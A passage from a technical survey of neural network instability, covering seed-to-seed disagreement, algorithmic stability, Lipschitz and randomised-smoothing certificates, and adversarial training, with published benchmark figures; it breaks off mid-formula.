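The medical case concerns ten models that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided $p=0.007$), although only 287 images came from that camera type. D'Amour and colleagues also compared two of the models closely and found that the models' predicted probabilities were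 about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but not on the new one, a difference the standard test would have missed.

### How many answers change

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* reports 100 training runs of a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points, but two runs typically disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network's accuracy varied by 0.10 points, and its runs disagreed on 20.7% of the images.

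The size of the initial difference between runs hardly matters. Changing one starting weight by a single bit produced 10.6% disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10, almost as much as changing every source of randomness at once. In one such pair, the accuracies were 41% and 31% after three passes through the data. A one-bit change altered none of the test answers of linear classifiers, but one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

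Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both networks identically to the end. They then measured the loss barrier, how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Changing one weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same change made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

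Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced the sensitivity, but even together they didn't remove it. Reordering neurons to match the two networks didn't lower the barriers, so the networks probably compute different functions rather than the same function with reordered neurons.

*Nondeterminism and Instability* seems to contradict this, because runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes still ended with nearly the full variation in accuracy. However, those runs kept receiving new randomness after they split, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. They also point out that two networks with no barrier between them can still answer individual examples differently.

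Language models vary in a similar way. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, across five seeds. Between training steps 256 and about 2,000, the models' predictions became less alike even though their loss kept falling. The larger models later became more alike, but the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. Predictions varied most for rare words and for content words, such as nouns.

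In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned one language model with five seeds on each of several tasks. Agreement between runs ranged from 98% on SST2 to 68% on COPA, where the model chooses between two options. COPA accuracy averaged 73%, so runs with unrelated errors would still have agreed on about 61% of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the seed affected the fine-tuning results of a much larger model more than any tested change to the data or method.

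### How much of the variation matters

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the test set in half to see whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

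The reason is that the runs make nearly independent errors. For two particular images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% the second. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$ out of $n$. Jordan estimates the variance of the error rate on the whole distribution as

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

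The sum is the variance that independent errors would cause on a finite test set. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The seed therefore determines which images a network gets wrong but would have almost no effect on its error rate on a very large test set.

Jordan also gives a short proof of an earlier result that links disagreement to error. Some images get the label "cat" from a share $q$ of runs and "dog" from the rest. If a share $q$ of these images really are cats, a random run is wrong on them with probability $2q(1-q)$, and two random runs disagree with the same probability. If this holds for every $q$, the overall disagreement rate equals the error rate. The CIFAR-10 runs in *Nondeterminism and Instability* come close, with 10.0% error and 10.7% disagreement. Much of the disagreement is therefore expected from imperfect models when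 the share of runs that vote for a label matches how often that label is correct.

One exception is Jordan's fine-tuning of BERT-large, a language model, where the long-run standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. Another is image classification, where it rose from 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet to 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The second result agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that differences between runs grow when the test data differ from the training data.

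### Seeds and input stability

Retraining can also change how well a model withstands small input changes. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST to about 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a verification program on 100 images per network to look for proof that no change within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.007 would alter the network's prediction. The program found proof for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

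The certified share falls sharply around this radius, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in radius of about 0.001. The seed slightly changes the radius that a network can withstand, and testing at the steepest part of the curve makes this small effect look large. Attacks on MNIST usually allow much larger changes, of 0.1 or more. The program was limited to five minutes per image, so a missing certificate does not prove that the answer can change.

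### Replacing one training example

Learning theorists use "algorithmic stability" for a third property, which concerns how much the learned function changes when one training example is replaced. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters learned from $n$ examples and $\hat\theta^{(i)}$ those learned after replacing example $i$ with a fresh one. In the version that El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) use in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, the algorithm is stable if, for a random new input $x$,

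$$\Pr\big(|\Phi(x;\hat\theta)-\Phi(x;\hat\theta^{(i)})|\le\epsilon\big)\ge1-\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is fixed and $\epsilon$ shrinks like a power of $1/n$. Algorithms with this property generalise well under mild assumptions. Earlier proofs for deep networks mostly required the parameters themselves to stay close, or became useless when the number of training steps far exceeded the number of examples.

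El Harzli and colleagues study the network with the smallest sum of squared weights that fits every label exactly. They prove that this procedure is algorithmically stable under three conditions:

- Some network with weight matrices of size at most $B$ fits the data, however large the data set grows.
- The output of the early layers, measured along the next layer's dominant direction, is already algorithmically stable.
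- That next layer has nearly rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number.

Keeping the weights small forces this number away from zero at the training points. The later layers must then turn it into a label in essentially the same way before and after the replacement. Without the low-rank layer, later layers can magnify a small difference, and El Harzli and colleagues construct an example where they do.

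The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable without explaining why they would be. Its bound also grows quickly with depth. For a network of $L$ layers with an exactly rank-one layer at position $k$, the change in the early layers may grow by a factor of order $B^{2L-k+1}$. With $B=2$, $L=10$ and $k=2$, that is over 500,000. If $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, bringing the bound below 1 would take more than $10^{11}$ examples, even ignoring the theorem's constant. The result describes a possible mechanism but guarantees little for ordinary networks.

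Neither algorithmic stability nor input stability implies the other. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, is algorithmically stable, but a linear classifier can still be easy to attack if its weights are spread over many coordinates. Conversely, suppose a rule outputs 1 for every input if the training set has an even number of positive labels, and $-1$ for every input otherwise. Changing the input never changes the output, but replacing one training example can reverse the output for every input.

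That rule is useless as a classifier, and an accurate classifier could not vary so much. When two models disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, so two models that each err on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%. Accuracy does not limit input instability in this way. For example, Salvatore and colleagues' conventional network was accurate on ordinary images but failed on all of them under attack.

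### Remedies for disagreement

Fixing the random seed only hides the instability. It makes a run repeatable if the software and hardware are also deterministic, but the resulting model is still an arbitrary one of the many that training could have produced. Even a tiny change to the data or the rounding can lead to a different model.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, reduce disagreement. In *Nondeterminism and Instability*, disagreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.7% between single networks to 6.9% between ensembles of two, 4.1% with five and 2.0% with twenty. Combining five snapshots from a single run takes less training and lowered disagreement to 6.1%, but each prediction still requires evaluating five networks. Averaging can cancel flaws that differ between networks but not those they share, so the lower disagreement is not evidence that ensembles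 would withstand attacks.

An ensemble's predictions also depend on which examples happened to be in its training set. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* reports tests on nine chemistry data sets in which each model was retrained on examples drawn at random, with repeats, from the same pool. Accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points between two retrainings, while 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions changed. Ordinary ensembles did not consistently reduce these changes. Bagging, which trains each network in the ensemble on its own random sample, cut them by 40% to 54%.

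That comparison probably overstates the stability of bagging. One random sample contains about 63% of the pool, but five together contain over 99%, so two bagged models are trained on almost the same data. They might agree less if a laboratory collected an entirely new pool for one of them.

Averaging the weights of several networks gives a single model that takes less compute to run than all of them together, but it works only when the loss barrier between the networks is low. Networks that diverge at the start of training usually have a high barrier between them, and averaging their weights can produce a model that is worse than either. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model makes averaging easier, although Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes raised the barriers between language models. Averaging weights from the later part of a single run did not consistently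 reduce disagreement in the chemistry tests.

More training data makes repeated runs agree only a little more. Across their language tasks, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between training-set size and agreement. On one of the chemistry data sets, doubling the data reduced the difference between two models' predicted probabilities by about 13%, but the share of changed answers did not fall steadily.

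D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behaviour an application needs. Using such tests to choose among equally accurate models does not make retraining more consistent, but it can find a better model when the runs really differ. In Le and Cao's experiment, networks with many certificates on half of the MNIST images also had many on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On photographs of Martian frost the correlation was as low as 0.31, though each half had only 50 images.

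Repeating a training run and keeping the best model works only if some run produces a good one. The average and standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues report for pixelated images imply that none of their 50 networks scored above 37%, less than half of their accuracy on ordinary images.

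## Regularisation, Lipschitz limits and certified defences

Many networks fit the same training data, and ordinary training tends to produce fragile ones. Regularisation narrows the choice by penalising some functions or excluding them. Engineers usually use it to improve accuracy on new data, so its effect on stability depends on what it limits.

### Ordinary regularisation

Weight decay keeps the weights small, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the noisiest examples. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one neuron. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. None of these methods directly limits how far the scores can move when every pixel changes slightly in the worst direction. Conventional training already includes several of them, but the resulting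 networks have robust accuracy at or near zero under standard attacks.

Researchers therefore mostly test these methods together with adversarial training, which provides some robust accuracy to improve. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, one of which works without gradients. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 was enough to return TRADES, a popular version of adversarial training, to the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. TRADES reached 54.39% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 53.74% for the next method.

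Early stopping helps because adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy on new images late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. According to *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), stopping plain adversarial training early gives roughly the same improvement as switching to TRADES.

Data augmentation can raise or lower robustness. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), stronger random colour changes lowered robust accuracy by 1.98 points, while randomly removing colour raised it by 0.69. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports significant gains from combining augmentation with weight averaging. In *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024), changing the training labels, for instance by making them less certain, had effects of 1% to 4% under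 AutoAttack.

A gradient penalty does much more, because it limits sensitivity to the input directly. A small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x\mathcal L\cdot\delta$, so training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y)\| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports results for an ImageNet transformer trained this way, without any attacked examples. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training of the time. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, and its training cost 60% as much as adversarial training with a three-step attack.

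This is good evidence that the loss causes much of the instability, since adding one term to it recovers about nine tenths of the benefit of adversarial training. But the penalty does not guarantee stability, because it limits the slope only at the training images, and the function can still become steep a short distance away.

### The gap between the top two scores

A Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere, and the bound it gives for two-class classifiers extends to any number of classes. Suppose a network $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm and turns an input $x$ into a list of scores $F(x)$, one per class. Let $M(x)$ be the gap between the highest score and the second highest, which must shrink to zero before the answer can change.

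Changing the input by a distance $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise its rival by equal amounts, $Lr/\sqrt2$ each, which shrinks the gap by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The input margin therefore satisfies

$$r_f(x)\;\ge\;\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction once $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other norms.

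If a network has Lipschitz constant $L=1$ and its top two scores for an image are 0.9 and 0.4, the gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.35. Researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so this image would pass the first two tests but not the third. If the top scores were 0.51 and 0.50, the certified radius would be only 0.007, although the Lipschitz constant is the same. Small weights alone therefore give no protection.

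A large gap is also useless without a limit on the slope. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A conventional ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with $L=1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24, and a gap of 0.34 is enough to certify that radius. A loose bound on $L$ does not help either. With Szegedy and colleagues' bound of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet, a gap of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

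Training therefore has to widen the gap while the architecture keeps $L$ fixed. One suitable loss adds a penalty of $\max(0,\sqrt2\,L\epsilon-M)$ for each training example, where $M$ is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score and $\epsilon$ is the desired radius. Like cross-entropy, this loss depends only on the scores at the training points. But the network cannot widen the gap by becoming steeper, so it has to keep the decision boundary away from those points. A loss computed only at the training points can therefore be enough if the architecture excludes steep functions.

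### Networks with a built-in limit

Limiting how much each layer can magnify a change in its input also limits how much the whole network can. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve length, so any number of them in a row has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

Engineers can use a penalty to pull the weights towards orthogonal matrices, but this gives only an approximate limit. They can also compute each weight matrix from free parameters with a formula whose result always meets the constraint. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead moved the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices at every training step and corrected small numerical errors once per pass through the data. Their network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some channels by one position. They chose shifts after proving that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped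 round at its edges, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The Lipschitz limit need not, in principle, exclude accurate classifiers. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, even when the networks are held to the same limit. One such function is the signed distance to a decision boundary, which Liu and Hansen use in their proof. It is not known whether the result extends to networks with several outputs.

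The limit excludes the standard attention layers of transformers. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper bound. Researchers have built modified versions with a bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made many copies of an image, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and had a network classify each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. They proved that the winner stays the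 same for every change to the image shorter than

$$R=\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, not the network $\Phi$.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the boundary between two classes is at distance $r$ from the image, the probability that a noisy copy stays on the same side as the image depends only on $r/\sigma$. The distance can therefore be calculated from the share of votes, and in this case $R=r$. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the same radius is safe for a boundary of any shape. Their formula is again a gap divided by a Lipschitz constant, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

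The noise is far longer than the changes it protects against. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph is about 194 long, while certified radii are around 1. Sutton and colleagues found that weaker noise almost never reveals a nearby boundary. Smoothing uses noise strong enough to cross such a boundary often and measures how often it does. The network also trains on noisy images so that it can recognise the copies, but the guarantee comes from the vote.

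Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$ and 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the winning class. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability $p_A$ of that class is at least 0.897. If the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, the certified radius is 0.63. With 60,000 votes the radius would be only 0.12, and if the lower limit for $p_A$ were 0.5 or less, the procedure would abstain and issue no certificate. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.9 with 100,000 copies and 0.75 with 100.

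An ordinary prediction needs fewer copies, but here too the classifier can abstain if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius.

Certificates take much longer than predictions. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues reduced the time to 6 seconds per image with 10,000 copies, while one earlier method took up to 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized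 Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$ but only 44% at $\sigma=1$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each image.

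### Changes to every pixel

Smoothing works poorly when an attacker may change every pixel. A certificate for $\ell_2$ radius $R$ covers changes of up to $R/\sqrt d$ in each of the $d$ pixel values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 therefore covers less than one brightness step per value. The usual size of an $\ell_\infty$ attack on ImageNet is 4/255, and covering it would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1.

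Other noise distributions cannot remove this difficulty. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that noise that protects every base classifier against $\ell_\infty$ changes of size $\epsilon$ must have a typical size of order $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in nearly all pixels. For $\epsilon=8/255$ and the same photograph, that is about 12, ignoring constants, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, so the noise would completely hide the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on dimension.

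The barrier applies to proofs that use only the votes. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), proofs that use more information about the base classifier could avoid it. Interval bound propagation, for example, uses the network's weights. It starts with lower and upper limits for every pixel and computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer. If the limits on the final scores do not overlap, the answer cannot change.

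These limits can be far too wide because the method doesn't account for how neurons vary together. If two neurons both equal $x$ and a third computes their difference, the third is always zero. But when $x$ can vary by 0.1 either way, the method gives the third neuron limits of −0.2 and 0.2. Engineers therefore train networks to keep the limits tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this technique as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

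### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. The best smoothing results now use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean up each noisy copy before classification. Using only existing models, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the method by training the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned up badly.

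The table compares recent results in the $\ell_2$ norm. Hu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network partly on generated images and trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius.

| Images | Method and model | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, 512 million parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | same network | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
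| CIFAR-10 | same network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, one transformer (Lei and colleagues) | 0.25 | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, ResNet-110 and a diffusion model (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | same models | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, 2 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, 2 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
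| ImageNet | Smoothing, 639 million parameters in two models (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | same models | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | same models, more noise | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

The smoothing results come from small samples because certificates are slow to compute. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points and is not clearly better than the 71% from 2022. The record at small radii is also uncertain on CIFAR-10, where both teams used 500 images. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 74.9% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5 for an older method, SmoothAdv, but Lei and colleagues give much lower figures.

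Lipschitz networks are much less accurate than conventional networks on ImageNet. The two-billion-parameter network for the smaller radius gets 57.0% of unaltered images right, while a conventional ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters gets about 76%. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a Lipschitz network gets 92.7% and Salvatore and colleagues' conventional network gets 94.78%. Smoothing keeps more of its accuracy on ImageNet, probably in part because it builds on strong pretrained models, but it needs thousands of evaluations per certificate.

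Larger networks and more data both still help. On 400 ImageNet classes, making Hu and colleagues' network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a network with four times as many parameters had higher clean accuracy but certified fewer images at the two larger radii. Extra data removed this problem. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. These results fit the theorems by Schmidt and colleagues and by Bubeck and Sellke, in which stability requires more examples and more parameters than accuracy does.

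### What a certificate covers

Hu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed architecture, using a gradient method and a loss that depends only on the training points. The network is provably stable and correct on 81.7% of test images at radius 0.14, so these features of deep learning do not make instability unavoidable on ordinary images, at least at small radii. In its strongest form, the concentration theorem of Shafahi and colleagues rules out stable, correct answers at distance 1 for nearly all images of pure static. That limit does not hold for photographs, since smoothing certifies such answers for 64% of ImageNet test images.

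The guarantee covers only changes up to the stated radius. A slight blur that alters 1% of the values in a photograph by 0.1 each has a length of 3.9, which is more than any radius in the table. A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large certified radius. A model can certify a new image without its label, but nobody can tell in advance whether the certified radius will be large enough. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts how often it will be, but only for images from the same source as the test set.

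A high average certified radius can hide images on which a classifier is not robust. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that existing methods of training for a higher average consistently make models less robust on difficult images. They obtained the highest average on CIFAR-10 partly by discarding such images during training.

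The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Smoothing is designed with a small chance of a wrong certificate, usually up to 0.1% per image. Certificates from Lipschitz constants are meant to have no chance of error, but one common method of estimating the constant approaches it from below, so stopping early leaves the estimate too low and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test that exploited flaws in one such program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on far more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

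Rounding can also invalidate certificates, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that even a program formally proved correct for exact arithmetic issued false certificates. An attacker who controls a network's weights can produce such certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's remedy is to calculate how much rounding can change the scores anywhere within the radius and require a gap between scores large enough to allow for it.

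## Adversarial training and the record of defences under attack

Adversarial training gives no certificates, but its networks often withstand attacks too large for most certificates to cover. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes up to 1.74 long in the $\ell_2$ norm, while Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify only 46.6% of images at radius 1. The method replaces the loss at each training example with the largest loss an attacker could cause nearby:

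$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(\Phi(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

### How the training works

Each training step begins with a search for the worst perturbation. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random $\delta$ and repeats

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal L)\big).$$

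Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range. The training program then keeps the perturbed images fixed and updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step computed on those images.

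A data set from Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two points, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both with label 1, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to $c=\tfrac14$. The classifier is linear with score $w\cdot x$, so the worst change moves every coordinate by $\tfrac14$ against the sign of its weight. The worst-case logistic loss at each point is therefore

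$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-w\cdot x+c\|w\|_1}\big).$$

The table compares one ordinary step with one adversarial step. Both start from $w=(1,1)$, use step size 1 and sum the losses. Each point pulls the weights towards itself with strength $1/(1+e^{s})$, where $s$ is its score.

| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the loss | (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) |
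| Scores | 0.75 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Strength of pull | 0.32 and 0.27 | 0.44 and 0.38 |
| Change in weights | (0.29, 0.21) | (0.20, 0.09) |
| Direction of $w$ in the long run | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Smallest $\ell_\infty$ input margin in the long run | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The attacker can erase the second coordinate of the first point, so adversarial training gives that coordinate less weight and eventually none. Ilyas and colleagues would call the coordinate a non-robust feature, though it predicts the label.

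No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, and PGD, which searches for it, may miss it. Training can then lower the loss by making the search fail instead of making the network stable. This happens most easily when training uses a single attack step. The network can learn to resist one-step attacks while longer attacks still defeat it.

### Defences that failed under adapted attacks

Researchers have proposed many defences besides adversarial training, including training detectors for altered inputs and trying to clean inputs before classification. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detection methods, mostly by designing attacks that fooled the classifier and the detector together.

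Another group of defences hid the gradient, for instance by adding a step with a flat or random output. Attacks that follow the gradient then failed, although small changes to the input could still fool the network. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. An attacker can get round a flat step by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. An attacker can also craft the change on a similar network and then use it against the defended one.

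Defenders had often tested their own methods with weak or badly tuned attacks, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published models and records any stronger attack that researchers find later.

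The extra record matters because fixed attacks can also be too weak for an unusual defence. These are some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries for changes of about 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the 2024 record network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
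| Layers based on a stable differential equation | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Activation that keeps only the largest values | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator before each activation function that blocks small variations around a channel's average value. The operator is flat in that range, so it hides part of the gradient. Under AutoAttack, the 2023 network scored 71.07% without the operator and 72.08% with it. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the operator lowered the second figure to 68.94%, erasing the gain.

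Four other published defences on the leaderboard have robust accuracies below 2%. Nearly all the high scores come from adversarially trained networks or from combinations that include one.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows how the record at 8/255 has risen. The first four rows come from RobustBench, and the last comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. WideResNets are convolutional networks with many channels per layer.

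| Year | Network and extra data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2, generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

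*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network as first on the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues reached their higher figure partly by training longer. A smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes, and the larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000.

Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the first two rows and by 9 in the following five years. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the leaderboard's best model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same attack size. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% and 44.07%.

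The 30 ImageNet leaderboard models in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255. In more recent work presented in 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a much higher 71.54% under AutoAttack, with a larger network and more generated images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that robustness improved considerably when a network first processed the image with a few convolutions instead of splitting it into separate patches.

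### Scaling laws and human accuracy

To find out whether scale could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven levels of image quality. For images that match real ones perfectly, their main formula predicts a loss of

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

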